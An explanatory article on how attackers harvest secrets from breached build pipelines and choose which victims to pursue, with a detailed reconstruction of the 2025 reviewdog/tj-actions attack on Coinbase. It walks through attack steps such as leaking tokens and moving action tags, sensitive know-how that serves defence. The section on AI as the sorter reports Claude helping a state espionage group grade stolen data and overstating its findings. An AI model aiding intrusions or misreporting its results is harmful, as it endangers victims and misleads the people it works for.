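# How attackers pick high-value victims from mass breaches of software build platforms

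## What a breached build platform gives an attacker

A build platform is an online service where many organisations run their build pipelines, the automated systems (also called CI/CD) that test, build and release software each time its code changes. These pipelines hold passwords and keys for logging in to other systems, and they run a lot of code written by outsiders. An attacker who corrupts one widely used piece of that code can reach the passwords and keys of thousands of organisations within hours.

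In March 2025 an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a small free component used by more than 23,000 repositories (stores of a project's code and its history) on the hosting website GitHub. Gil, Hahami and colleagues traced the intrusion for the security company Palo Alto Networks in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, and found that its first known target was one company, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. How an attacker gets from 23,000 repositories to one company depends on what a build pipeline holds and whose code can read it.

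### One build job, from code change to release

A project on GitHub defines its pipeline in a text file, called a workflow, stored with its code. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) describes how a workflow runs. The workflow starts when a programmer proposes or merges a change. GitHub sends each job in it to a runner, usually a fresh virtual machine that exists only for that job, and gives the runner the credentials the job needs. The runner copies the project's code, fetches the outside components listed in the workflow, and runs the install, compile and test steps. It sends its logs to GitHub. If the job is a release, the runner also uploads the finished package to a public registry, from which users and other programs download it.

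The outside components are GitHub Actions, reusable pieces of code for common tasks, so that each project doesn't have to write its own. Fares and colleagues give an example from Excalidraw, an open-source drawing tool whose workflow measures the program's size on each proposed change. The job has two steps, and both run code from outside the project. GitHub maintains the code that copies the repository onto the runner. The code that measures the size belongs to an unrelated account, and the workflow passes it the job's access token, a string that lets its holder act as a user or an application.

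That is a modest case. Across 2,722 workflows from nine large technology companies, Fares and colleagues found a median of three reused actions, but one workflow at Meta called actions 131 times, and 36 of those calls were to components from outside its own repository. Google, another of the nine, is also a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models).

### Where the secrets are, and why a stranger's code can read them

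A secret is a password, token or key that a build job needs to reach another system. The project's owners store it with GitHub, which supplies it to the runner during the job. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists several kinds of secret, including access keys, GitHub personal access tokens, private encryption keys and tokens for npm, the registry where JavaScript programmers publish packages. Some pipelines also hold a signing key, which a publisher uses to mark software as its own so that computers accept it.

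An action can read these secrets because it runs on the same machine as the rest of the job, with nothing isolating the step that measures file sizes from the step that publishes the product. GitHub's guidance on secure use warns that one compromised action could reach every secret configured for the repository and might use the job's token to write to the repository. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners* page, however, the runner clears from memory any secret that neither the workflow nor its actions refer to. A determined attacker can still reach the others. GitHub also blanks out secrets in the logs, but it describes this as protection against accidents, since malicious code can disguise a secret before printing it.

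Getting the secrets out is easy too. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in its March security roadmap that its hosted runners could open outgoing connections to anywhere on the internet, and it promised a firewall. It also promised finer control over which workflows receive a secret, because at the time owners could assign secrets only to a whole repository or organisation.

An attacker's gain depends heavily on the kind of secret stolen. GitHub gives each job its own token, which works for one repository and expires when the job ends, so an attacker has minutes or less to use it. An older "classic" personal access token opens every repository its owner can access, across all the owner's organisations, and keeps working after the job ends. A compromised action that exposes almost nothing in one project can therefore expose a whole company's code through another.

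### Tags and hashes

A workflow must specify which version of an action to run. It can use a tag, which is a label such as "v4" that the action's maintainers can move from one version of the code to another. It can also use a commit hash, a long string computed from one version of the code, so the hash no longer matches if anyone alters the code. Engineers call this second method pinning to a hash.

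Maintainers move tags so that projects receive the latest fixes automatically. A project that asks for v4 of an action gets whichever version the tag currently points to, because GitHub looks up the tag at each run. An attacker who gains write access to the action's repository can therefore move the tag to a malicious version, and every project that names the tag will fetch the bad code at its next build. When GitHub (2026) introduced a countermeasure in October, it pointed out that this happens without any change to the victim's own repository, so a company that inspects its own files for tampering will find none.

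The malicious version is available to every user at once, but it runs only where a job starts before somebody moves the tag back. For reviewdog/action-setup, another action that the attacker poisoned in March 2025, CISA gives a window of under two hours. A project that builds many times a day would probably have run the malicious version in that time, unlike one that builds weekly.

Actions also call other actions, which widens an attacker's reach. Gil and colleagues found 3,047 public repositories that used reviewdog/action-setup directly. They then traced its indirect use through the actions that relied on it, and at the third step they counted 159,986 repositories, most of whose owners had presumably never heard of the original action.

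Pinning an action to a hash prevents a moved tag from affecting the workflow. GitHub recommends it, but few projects do it. Among the 382 workflows in *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025), only 6.3% pinned at least one action to a hash, while 93.7% used a tag for at least one. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to require hashes (GitHub, 2025).

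Projects that do make the switch often make it only on the main branch. Many maintain older releases on separate branches, each with its own copy of the workflow. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, audited 474,490 such branches and found that 47.3% still had a weakness that the maintainers had already fixed on the main branch. Of the branches to which a fix for unpinned actions applied, 91.6% had not received it. Some of these branches are dormant and may never run a build again, but in a sample from the study, about half of the vulnerable ones had received changes in the previous two years.

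A pinned action may call another action by tag, which leaves the same vulnerability in the nested action. To address this, GitHub (2026) made lockfiles generally available on 28 October. The workflow keeps its readable tags, but GitHub runs the exact versions recorded in the lockfile, including those of nested actions. A lockfile does not guarantee that the recorded versions are harmless.

### Exposed, stolen, used, chosen

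Reports of these attacks tend to lead with the largest number available, usually the number of projects that used the poisoned tool. Four narrower terms describe what happened to any one project. Suppose 10,000 projects use an action that formats release notes, and an attacker points its tag to malicious code for six hours. The figures in this example are invented.

| Word | Meaning | Organisations left | Why the number fell |
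|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | A secret was within the malicious code's reach | 1,400 | The other 8,600 ran no build in those six hours |
| Stolen | The attacker took a copy | 1,250 | 150 runners blocked unknown outgoing connections |
| Used | Somebody tried the secret | 350 | 900 had lost only job tokens, which expired first |
| Chosen | The attacker deliberately picked the owner | 4 | The attacker read through the working keys and pursued four companies |

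The secrets of the 1,250 are the harvest, meaning everything an attacker collects from one breach. Triage is sorting the harvest to decide whom to pursue, and a follow-on attack is a break-in at one of the four companies using a stolen secret. Of the four words, "used" and "chosen" are the easiest to confuse. An attacker can write a script that tries every key in the harvest to see which still work. Each of those 350 owners would then find a strange login in its records, whether or not the attacker had chosen that owner.

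Counts from real attacks shrink in a similar way, at least over the first steps. In November 2026 attackers used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to propose malicious changes to 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. The code that steals secrets ran in more than 1,800 of them, or about 3%, according to Zorz (2026) in *Check your GitHub repos*. For the tj-actions attack, SC Media's *GitHub Action attack initially set sights on Coinbase* gives a figure of 23,000 vulnerable repositories, but the security company Endor Labs found only 218 that had leaked secrets. Even that smaller figure counts repositories whose secrets were exposed, whether or not anyone took them. The malicious code in the mass phase printed secrets into build logs, many of them public, and anyone can copy a secret from a public log without leaving a record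 that the owner can check.

Attacks also don't always follow the table's order, and stolen secrets aren't always used successfully. The attacker chose Coinbase before stealing anything from it. A token with write access to one of Coinbase's repositories then leaked, but according to Gil and colleagues, the attacker was unable to use Coinbase's secrets.

### Three routes to a chosen victim

An attacker can choose one victim first and widen the attack later. The attacker finds a component that the victim's pipeline runs and writes malicious code that acts only in that pipeline. Other users of the component may notice nothing unless the attacker widens the attack. The Coinbase case followed this route.

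Attackers can also use malicious code to steal whatever it finds from everyone, then search the stolen data for names worth pursuing. Examples include the breach of Codecov in 2021 and the theft of Heroku and Travis CI tokens in 2022. Programmers use these three services to test or run their code. Because the attacker sorts the data on their own computers, outsiders learn of it only when follow-on attacks begin.

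An attacker can also harvest secrets and pass them, by sale or by arrangement, to another group that chooses the victims. Several campaigns of 2026 may have worked this way. In such cases, the group that poisoned the tool may have had no particular victim in mind, and evidence about its motives does little to explain why the second group attacked one company and not another.

### What counts as evidence of choice

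Malicious code that names its victim is the best evidence of deliberate targeting, because a company's name doesn't end up in a program by accident. Gil and colleagues found such code in the history of tj-actions/changed-files, written to look for a specific Coinbase repository. Such code identifies only the victim it names, however, and they could not say whether the attacker had prepared similar code for other organisations. The code in a harvest-first attack need not name a victim.

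Platform logs can show an account studying one company's repositories before an attack, or downloading a few victims' code while ignoring thousands of others it could access just as easily. The second pattern is especially informative because it includes the victims the attacker passed over. But logs have gaps. Gil and colleagues note that the audit log on GitHub's free tier does not record changes to tags, the step that poisons an action, and the accounts behind the March 2025 attack were no longer publicly visible by the time the researchers looked.

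The strength of investigators' statements depends on their evidence. A platform operator that can see all its customers' records can say whether an intruder singled some of them out. An outside firm usually sees less, so it helps when a second firm agrees. Researchers at Wiz, another security company, also concluded that Coinbase was the original target, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Such agreement is weaker evidence if both firms worked from the same public traces. A famous name on a list of victims is hardly evidence at all, because a tool with 23,000 users will have some famous ones regardless of the attacker's intended target.

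For the same reason, a victim's own announcement is weak evidence that the attacker singled it out. CISA told organisations that had run the poisoned actions to identify the secrets exposed in their logs, treat them as compromised and replace them immediately. A careful company does this, and may tell its customers, without knowing whether anyone copied the secrets. If its records show a secret leaving the runner or a login with a stolen key, it can report the theft or the login, but those records don't cover the other organisations in the harvest. The company can't tell whether it was singled out without knowing how the attacker treated those organisations, and only the platform, an investigator with many clients or the attacker is likely to know that.

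## Why an attacker with thousands of victims pursues only a few

A harvest of several thousand secrets costs almost nothing to keep and a good deal to use. Each key opens an unfamiliar system. Somebody has to work out what the system is, whether it holds anything worth taking and how to get it out, and any login may give the breach away. A victim is worth pursuing when:

chance of success × value > cost of the work + expected loss from discovery

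The chance of success is the probability that the secret still works and leads to something the attacker can take. Value is what the attacker gains, which is money for a criminal and might be a weapon design for a spy. The work includes the time and computing spent on this one victim, but not the original breach, which is already done. The expected loss from discovery is the probability that this use exposes the operation, multiplied by what the attacker would then lose. Most of that loss is the use of the other stolen secrets, because owners who learn of a breach replace them.

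*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) has a shorter version of the rule, in which an attack is worthwhile if its benefit, multiplied by the chance that the defender fails to block it, exceeds its cost. That version treats each attack separately, but the rule here needs the discovery term because one noisy login can make thousands of other secrets useless.

### The price of opening one stolen key

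Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker holds 10,000 sets of stolen credentials. Opening a set takes $100 of work, and 1% of the sets yield $5,000 while the rest yield nothing. Ignoring the risk of discovery, the average set returns $50, so an attacker who opens sets at random loses an average of $50 on each. A set is worth opening only if its chance of yielding $5,000 is above 2%.

Now suppose that 200 of the sets have a visible sign of value, such as a well-known company's name in a repository address, and that 60 of those 200 pay. Each of these sets returns $1,500 on average for $100 of work. The attacker opens the 200 and ignores the other 9,800, including 40 that would have paid.

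If the work costs $1 instead of $100, the sign hardly matters. The attacker should open every set, because even an unmarked one returns about $20 on average.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a 2010 paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost barely depends on the number of victims, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Spam is scalable. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, which reported on a talk by Herley, explained that sending 10 million emails costs hardly more than sending 5 million. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and must earn more from each. Herley argued that this works only where value is visible and concentrated among a few people. His example was wealth in the United States, where by his figure fewer than 2% of people have more than the average, so an attacker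 after wealth does worse by targeting almost anyone else.

In a build-platform breach, the theft is scalable because the same malicious code can copy secrets from one project or a thousand. The follow-on attack usually isn't scalable, so attackers can steal secrets from far more companies than they pursue.

An attack that works on one victim can lose money when tried on a whole population. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley gave the example of a bank password based on a dog's name. An attacker who knows the name may occasionally get into an account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts are worth.

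### Triage and its false positives

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats the choice of victims as a classification problem. Some targets are viable, meaning that attacking them is profitable, but the attacker can't tell for certain which. The attacker scores each target on whatever is visible and attacks those above some cut-off. Attacking a target that yields nothing is a false positive and wastes the whole effort, while leaving a viable target alone is a false negative.

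Under this model, attacking everyone is profitable only if the share of viable targets exceeds C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an attack and G is the net gain from a success. If 1% of targets are viable, a success must earn more than 99 times what a failure costs.

When attacking everyone is unprofitable, the best cut-off score for choosing targets depends heavily on how rare viable targets are. Herley considered a case in which a success earns nine times the cost of a failure, and the score ranks a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. If one target in ten is viable, the most profitable plan attacks about 82% of the viable targets. If one in a hundred is viable, it attacks only 34% of them. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore reduces successful attacks by a factor of 24, because the attacker has to be much pickier to avoid attacking too many non-viable targets.

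The same reasoning suggests that many victims escape a follow-on attack even though their stolen secrets were worth using. A company that saw no such attack can't conclude that it had nothing of value.

Differences among victims also protect them. When Herley split the viable targets in the second case into 20 groups, each needing its own kind of attack, the share attacked fell from 34% to about 2%. Credentials stolen from build pipelines vary in the same way, since they include cloud keys, publishing tokens and code-hosting tokens from companies whose systems have little in common.

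Herley also warned that "rich does not mean viable". A criminal who steals a bank password but can't move the money irreversibly has wasted the effort. Likewise, a famous company's name on a stolen token is a sign of value, but the attacker learns little from it about what the token can open.

The paper's title refers to an easy way of improving the score. Sending a scam email takes almost no effort, but corresponding with each person who replies takes work. An absurd story about West African millions puts off nearly everyone who would eventually have seen through it, so those who do reply are the most likely to pay. Herley suggested that defenders could exploit the same weakness by adding plausible but worthless targets. In a harvest, those would be decoy credentials.

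His evidence about real scammers is thin, however. He counted how many scam emails mentioned Nigeria (51% in one online collection), but he had no data on which emails succeeded, as Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* pointed out. Beginners who earn very little might have sent many of them. The arithmetic of false positives holds either way, but it doesn't prove that attackers act on it.

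### What discovery does to the sums

Herley's 2012 model assumes that the risk of arrest is negligible. Even without that risk, an attacker can lose the use of the stolen secrets if the breach is exposed. If each use of a secret has a 1% chance of exposing the breach, the probability that it stays hidden through n uses is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.90 after 10 uses and 0.37 after 100.

The table adds this risk to the invented example, assuming that exposure makes every remaining secret worthless at once.

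| Plan | $100 a set, no discovery | $1 a set, no discovery | $1 a set, 1% risk per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open all 10,000, in random order | Loses $500,000 | Earns $490,000 | Earns about $4,900 |
| Open only the 200 marked sets | Earns $280,000 | Earns $299,800 | Earns about $130,000 |

Once the risk of detection is included, an attacker who opens sets at random gets through about 100 on average before the breach is discovered, and most of those are worthless. So even if each set takes little work to open, pursuing every victim isn't sensible. The attacker can use only a limited number of sets and should start with the best prospects.

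An attacker can sort victims by reading the owners' names in a stolen file, which alerts nobody, or by trying the keys, which could alert someone because each attempt counts as a use. A careful attacker would read first and try few keys, but one in a hurry might try them all.

### When to spend a secret capability

Timing involves a similar trade-off. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled an attacker who holds a single way into a rival's systems and must decide when to use it. They described it with these terms:

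- Stealth (S) is the probability that the capability will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence (P) is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker leaves it alone.
- The stakes (s) are what the attacker would gain by using it at a given moment. The attacker knows today's stakes, but only the odds of tomorrow's.

The attacker picks a threshold, T, and acts only when the stakes reach it. If G(T) is the average gain on those occasions and w is the worth today of a dollar next period, the value of the capability is:

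V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

An attacker with a low threshold uses the capability often for modest gains, but risks having nothing left when a great opportunity comes. Axelrod and Iliev illustrated this with a die roll that sets the stakes each year, with w at 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence. If persistence is only 0.1, the capability will probably be gone by next year, so the attacker should use it on any roll. If persistence is 1, the attacker should wait for a four or higher. If the payoffs double with each number, from 1 to 32, that threshold rises to five. High stealth lowers the threshold, because an attacker who is likely to keep the capability after using it has less reason to wait.

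Among stolen build secrets, a single job's token has almost no persistence, while a classic personal access token has a great deal. Once a mass breach becomes public and agencies tell every user to replace their keys, the persistence of all the stolen secrets drops sharply at the same time, so even a patient attacker has to hurry.

Axelrod and Iliev tested their model against four historical cases, with mixed results. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, fits well. It relied on four undisclosed software flaws, any of which somebody might have fixed, and its users struck early when the stakes were high. Routine Chinese espionage was harder to explain, because the attackers kept using up their capabilities for modest gains. Axelrod and Iliev suggested that the attackers may have expected low persistence, or high stealth against careless targets. Both explanations are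 plausible, but outsiders can't measure persistence or stealth, so the model can explain almost any timing after the fact.

### How criminals and states should differ

Axelrod and Iliev treat the stakes as constant for criminals exploiting stolen card data, so the best policy is to use the data as soon and for as long as possible. A criminal with secrets stolen from a build platform is in much the same position, because one company's money is as good as another's and the secrets lose value daily. The decision rule then predicts that the criminal will start quickly, pursue victims in order of expected cash, and stop when the next one would cost more than it returns. The criminal might then sell the remaining secrets, as may have happened in several campaigns of 2026.

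A state intelligence service may want something that only one organisation has. That can be worth more to the service than everything it could take from the other victims, and every login elsewhere puts that goal at risk. The service therefore has reason to use very few of the stolen secrets and may wait months for the right moment, leaving thousands of other victims alone, much as state groups have done after poisoning software updates. If the breach is already public, the service has reason to go after its main target immediately.

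*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper on AI systems shared by many financial firms, describes a state actor preparing for disruption as nearly indifferent to cost. The paper argues that expense and the fear of retaliation keep most attackers away from the best-defended shared systems, but not this rare kind. It adds that past attacks are a poor guide to what such an attacker would do, because they were largely criminal. The argument is theoretical, but it is a good reason not to infer from a run of thefts for money that nobody would use a build breach to reach one heavily defended target.

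In practice, state-aligned and criminal attackers overlap. According to SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware* (December 2025), some state-aligned hackers moonlight for ransomware gangs, and some use extortion to hide their real work. An attack that looks like a criminal's may therefore have had another purpose.

### AI as the sorter

People used to sort stolen data, but AI now does much of this work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's Claude model against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. At one technology company, the group had Claude search databases, pick out proprietary information and grade it by intelligence value. In the report's example of this process, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator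 for five to twenty minutes.

The people running the campaign had picked the 30 targets themselves. Claude helped them decide what to take from a victim, which is a different task from selecting victims in a mass breach. It also claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. These were false positives in Herley's sense, and people had to spend time checking them.

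A month later, SentinelLABS described something closer to sorting stolen data by owner. Ransomware crews were using language models to find lucrative targets in dumps of leaked data. The models also helped with foreign languages. A Russian speaker might overlook a file called "Fatura", which is Turkish for invoice, but a model wouldn't. SentinelLABS cautioned that most of what is known comes from AI companies' own reports and that a few cases are easy to overinterpret.

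*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of searching half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. A conventional scanning tool processed the archive for $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, but nearly a third of its hits were wrong. A language model found more than 600, with under 5% wrong, for $60 to $100, which is well under a dollar per employee even at 2025 prices. Searching the whole archive for blackmail material would have cost several thousand dollars, because it required a stronger model to connect many emails. People send fewer passwords by email now than Enron's staff did, so the comparison between the tools is more informative than the counts.

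By 2026 the practice had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They tested the credentials they found and graded them for resale. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, searched them for embedded secrets and sent the verified ones to a chat group organised into more than 100 types. An ordinary scanning program did the searching, so not all of this sorting needed AI. But AI agents did nearly all the work when another affiliate copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

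The same report describes a Russian espionage group that was looking for a narrower set of victims. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi, then combined guest records with data from the guests' devices to pick out people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers. It also used AI to organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

Anthropic concluded that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the payoff largely unchanged, which "makes previously marginal targets viable". In the invented example, the cost falls from $100 towards $1. AI also weakens the protection that Herley found in variety, because an agent can adapt to an unfamiliar system without a specialist's help. It may also widen the choice of tools to breach. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI cuts the fixed cost of finding flaws,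 so attackers can profit from little-used software they once ignored.

AI doesn't reduce the risk of discovery in the same way. An AI agent can read stolen data without being detected, but if it tries every stolen key, it leaves as many traces as a person would, and leaves them faster. Cheap AI should therefore push attackers who fear exposure to sort victims more carefully, and those who don't to pursue everybody. Extortion gangs already differ roughly like this, though for commercial reasons. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) reports that a campaign linked to the INC and Lynx groups used AI to hack more often, to make up for victims increasingly refusing to pay. Another group, FulcrumSec, uses AI to study each victim's data and justify a high price. It demanded $25 million from the drug company Novo Nordisk after claiming to have taken 1.3 terabytes of its data.

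In the cases Anthropic studied up to August 2026, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets and in turning the results into money.

### Misjudged value and the wish for attention

The decision rule depends on attackers knowing roughly what a victim is worth, and often they don't. Herley calculated that an attacker earns about one seven-thousandth of what they expected if they overestimate how common viable targets are by a factor of ten, overestimate the gain relative to cost by a factor of five, and overrate their ability to tell good targets from bad. Small budgets also distort choices. If each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, an attacker with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success, even if a success is worth enough to make the plan profitable in the long run.

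Attackers who are good at breaking in may not be good at judging which victims are valuable. Uren describes a hacker who breached nine Mexican government agencies within weeks with AI's help, and another who broke into at least 14 companies. Both struggled to turn their access into cash. An investigator who assumed they chose these victims for their market value could be wrong.

Other attackers want to be noticed. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who tracked 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, breached at least 14, and published a service for looking up a political movement's associates by name. FulcrumSec wants money, but it also seeks publicity to pressure its victims, and once sent a well-known malware-research account a report that explained the design of its logo. For these attackers, a famous victim has value beyond its data, and well-timed exposure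 is part of the gain.

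## Aiming the malicious code at one company: reviewdog, tj-actions and Coinbase

The attack on Coinbase began in SpotBugs, a free tool that finds bugs in Java programs, more than three months before the attacker touched anything belonging to the company. The route to Coinbase ran through two other open-source projects, reviewdog and tj-actions, and in each project the attacker found a token that gave access to the next. Gil and colleagues traced the route backwards, publishing the Coinbase end on 20 March 2025 and the SpotBugs end on 2 April. SecurityWeek reported that they had confirmed their findings with the maintainers of SpotBugs and reviewdog.

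### From SpotBugs to reviewdog

On 28 November 2024 a SpotBugs maintainer put a personal access token into a workflow in sonar-findbugs, one of the project's repositories, to get round a problem with its build pipeline. The workflow ran when an outsider proposed a change, and gave the outsider's code access to secrets. On 6 December the attacker proposed a change to a script that the workflow used, and the altered script leaked the token.

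The token had the maintainer's access rights, including to the main SpotBugs repository, and it still worked three months later. At 10:50 UTC on 11 March 2025, the attacker used it to invite a throwaway account into the main repository as a member. Two minutes later, the new member added a branch containing a malicious workflow and deleted it within a second, which was long enough to start a job. GitHub supplied the job with the repository's secrets, and the workflow encrypted them so that only the attacker could read them.

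Those secrets included a personal access token belonging to a maintainer of both SpotBugs, a Java tool, and reviewdog, a project that automates code review. Gil and colleagues estimate that the token gave access to both projects. The projects had no relevant technical connection, but they shared this maintainer, who had stored a credential for one inside the other.

Investigators first suspected that the attacker had made a harmless contribution to reviewdog and waited for an invitation, because the project automatically invited contributors to join and gave them write access. An update to Wiz's *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025) ruled this out, because the project's owner, with GitHub's help, had traced the tampering to a genuine member's compromised account. The automatic invitations may still have made the project easier to attack, since each extra member with write access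 had another token worth stealing. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* wrongly attributed the incident to a handover of control until April 2026, when a correction named the unsafe type of workflow as the root cause.

The published dates also disagree. In the talk *And I Would've Gotten Away With It, Too*, McCarthy (2025), who leads cloud risk research at Wiz, puts the first theft in November and the second in December but gives no exact days. Gil and colleagues give times down to the second and checked the March invitation with the maintainer, so their dates are probably more accurate.

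### Through a dependency into tj-actions

At 18:42 on 11 March, the attacker pointed the v1 tag of reviewdog/action-setup to a malicious version. The tag pointed to a clean version again at 20:31. Every job that fetched v1 in those 109 minutes ran the attacker's code, including one that belonged to tj-actions/changed-files.

The workflow that tested changed-files used a sister action, tj-actions/eslint-changed-files, which ran reviewdog/action-setup. The same workflow held a personal access token for the project's bot account, which could write to the changed-files repository. The malicious code copied the token from the runner's memory into the job's log.

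The attacker had broken into the pipeline that built changed-files and now held a token that could alter the tool, but its users were still running clean code.

The malicious version of reviewdog/action-setup would have exposed the secrets of any project that ran it, and only the short time it was live limited the number of projects affected. Wiz read the quick reversal as a sign that the attacker had achieved a narrow goal and wanted to stay hidden. The researcher Adnan Khan publicly pointed to reviewdog on 16 March, two days after the much larger attack on tj-actions. Other projects that had leaked secrets on 11 March therefore had no reason to replace them for five days.

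### The evidence that the attacker was aiming at Coinbase

On 12 March a newly discovered account forked (copied) three public Coinbase repositories, onchainkit, agentkit and x402, in under four minutes. Forking is routine on GitHub and proves little, but the account then began experimenting with agentkit, a toolkit that lets AI agents carry out blockchain transactions, and left the other two alone.

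The same account copied tj-actions/changed-files that afternoon and practised creating and deleting two of its tags, v39 and v47. Coinbase's agentkit workflow used v39, which was about seven major versions behind v46.0.1, the release CISA lists as fixing the compromise. The use of v39 is more telling than the copies, because someone interested in the action's users generally would have had little reason to practise on such an old version. Gil and colleagues reported no similar match for v47.

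On 13 March another throwaway account copied agentkit twice. The attacker used this account to prepare the version of changed-files that looked for the Coinbase repository by name. Gil and colleagues recovered the deleted logs of agentkit's workflow and found that it had fetched and run this version on 14 March. Wiz found the same malicious version and connected the log to a change whose author impersonated a Coinbase employee.

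The two firms' overlapping findings aren't fully independent. Wiz credits San Tran with finding the earliest sign of the Coinbase connection, on 15 March, and says the timeline Gil and colleagues published resembles the private report it had sent to Coinbase. Coinbase told Wiz that somebody had tried to compromise agentkit and failed. This confirmation is a more useful check, because Coinbase could look at records that outsiders couldn't.

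Gil and colleagues think the attacker probably targeted agentkit to use it for further compromises. In their copy of the repository, the attacker experimented with releasing one of agentkit's nightly builds, which would fit a plan to tamper with the software Coinbase published. In that case, the intended victims might have been agentkit's users, and Coinbase another step toward reaching them. But the attacker may only have been testing how the repository's workflows behaved, and the attempt stopped too early to tell which.

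It is also unclear when the attacker chose Coinbase. A Coinbase maintainer added changed-files to agentkit's pipeline on 7 March. Four days later the attacker used the SpotBugs token for the first time in three months. Gil and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have been monitoring projects that depended on changed-files and waiting for a valuable one. Hahami (2025), one of those colleagues, is firmer in the conference talk *Not Just a Pipeline Leak*, describing the attacker as "patiently waiting to spear-target Coinbase".

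The timing is suggestive, but waiting for a valuable user of changed-files would have required the attacker to work out the whole route through reviewdog in advance. Until 11 March, the attacker had no known token for tj-actions, only one for SpotBugs. Alternatively, the attacker might have obtained the tj-actions token first and searched the action's users for a wealthy one the next day. That would fit the copying of three Coinbase repositories in quick succession, two of which the attacker then dropped, but the four-day gap would be a coincidence.

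### What the attacker got from Coinbase

At 15:10 UTC on 14 March, agentkit's workflow ran the malicious version and leaked a token with write access to everything in the repository. Gil and colleagues state that the attacker obtained this token. Anyone holding it might have been able to add malicious code to agentkit. The token gave access only to that open-source repository, not to the exchange's customer accounts.

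The attacker doesn't seem to have been able to use the token, most likely because it was one of the short-lived tokens GitHub issues for each job. Gil and colleagues don't say which kind it was, so this is an inference from the fact that a workflow's permissions control those per-job tokens. It would explain why the attacker got nothing usable after spending months reaching Coinbase.

An outside researcher warned Coinbase that its pipeline was running malicious code, and a maintainer removed the workflow at 16:37. By then a job token would already have expired, so the removal probably didn't stop the attacker from using it, but it did prevent the next run from leaking another.

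Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack had caused no damage to agentkit or any other Coinbase asset. The company had an interest in reporting no damage, but Gil and colleagues also concluded that the attacker hadn't been able to publish packages, and no later account contradicts this.

### The general attack: 23,000 users and 218 leaks

At 16:57, twenty minutes after Coinbase removed its workflow, the attacker moved every tag of tj-actions/changed-files to a new malicious version. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, counted 361 of them. Without trying to find Coinbase, the new code searched the runner's memory for secrets in any project that ran it and printed them in the job's log.

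The security company StepSecurity noticed the attack because its monitoring tool had recorded the addresses that build jobs normally contacted, and a job using the action contacted a new one, from which the malicious code was downloading a script. Kurmi (2025) describes the detection in *When 'Changed Files' Changed Everything* and says that GitHub removed the action at about 14:00 UTC the next day, after it had been available for roughly 21 hours.

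Early reports already gave the figure of 23,000 repositories, including Endor Labs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack* (Stiliadis, 2025) on 15 March. Kurmi lists GitHub, Hugging Face, HashiCorp, Meta and Microsoft among the repositories' owners. Researchers had to check the repositories' build logs to find out how many had leaked anything. Endor Labs and GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked secrets, both did this. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports Endor Labs' results.

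| | Endor Labs | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories found to refer to the action | 5,416 | About 14,000 |
| Ran during the period examined | 614 repositories | 1,104 workflow runs |
| Result | 218 repositories leaked secrets | 276 runs showed signs of the attack |

The first row differs partly because GitGuardian searched six months of changes to workflow files, which could include projects that had since stopped using the action. The later rows aren't directly comparable either, because one repository can have several runs. But both firms found that the attack hit hundreds of projects.

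Endor Labs' 218 repositories are about 1% of the 23,000. The number fell mostly because nearly nine in ten of the 5,416 repositories didn't run the action during the period examined. Some of the rest had pinned it to a commit hash, and others had run it before the attacker moved the tags. GitGuardian found that about 30% of the changes it examined used a pinned version. In 15 of the runs that the attack reached, the malicious code found no secrets to print.

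GitGuardian counted 603 leaked secrets, of which 466, or 77%, were temporary GitHub tokens. An attacker can pause a workflow run to gain time before such a token expires, but Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted in Raywood's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens*, had seen no sign of this in the attack.

The other 137 secrets were potentially more serious. GitGuardian found cloud keys for Amazon Web Services, credentials for the software registry Docker Hub and GitHub personal access tokens. By the time it tested the leaked secrets, it could verify only 1% as valid, or about six. That figure reflects how quickly owners replaced their secrets more than how many worked on 14 March.

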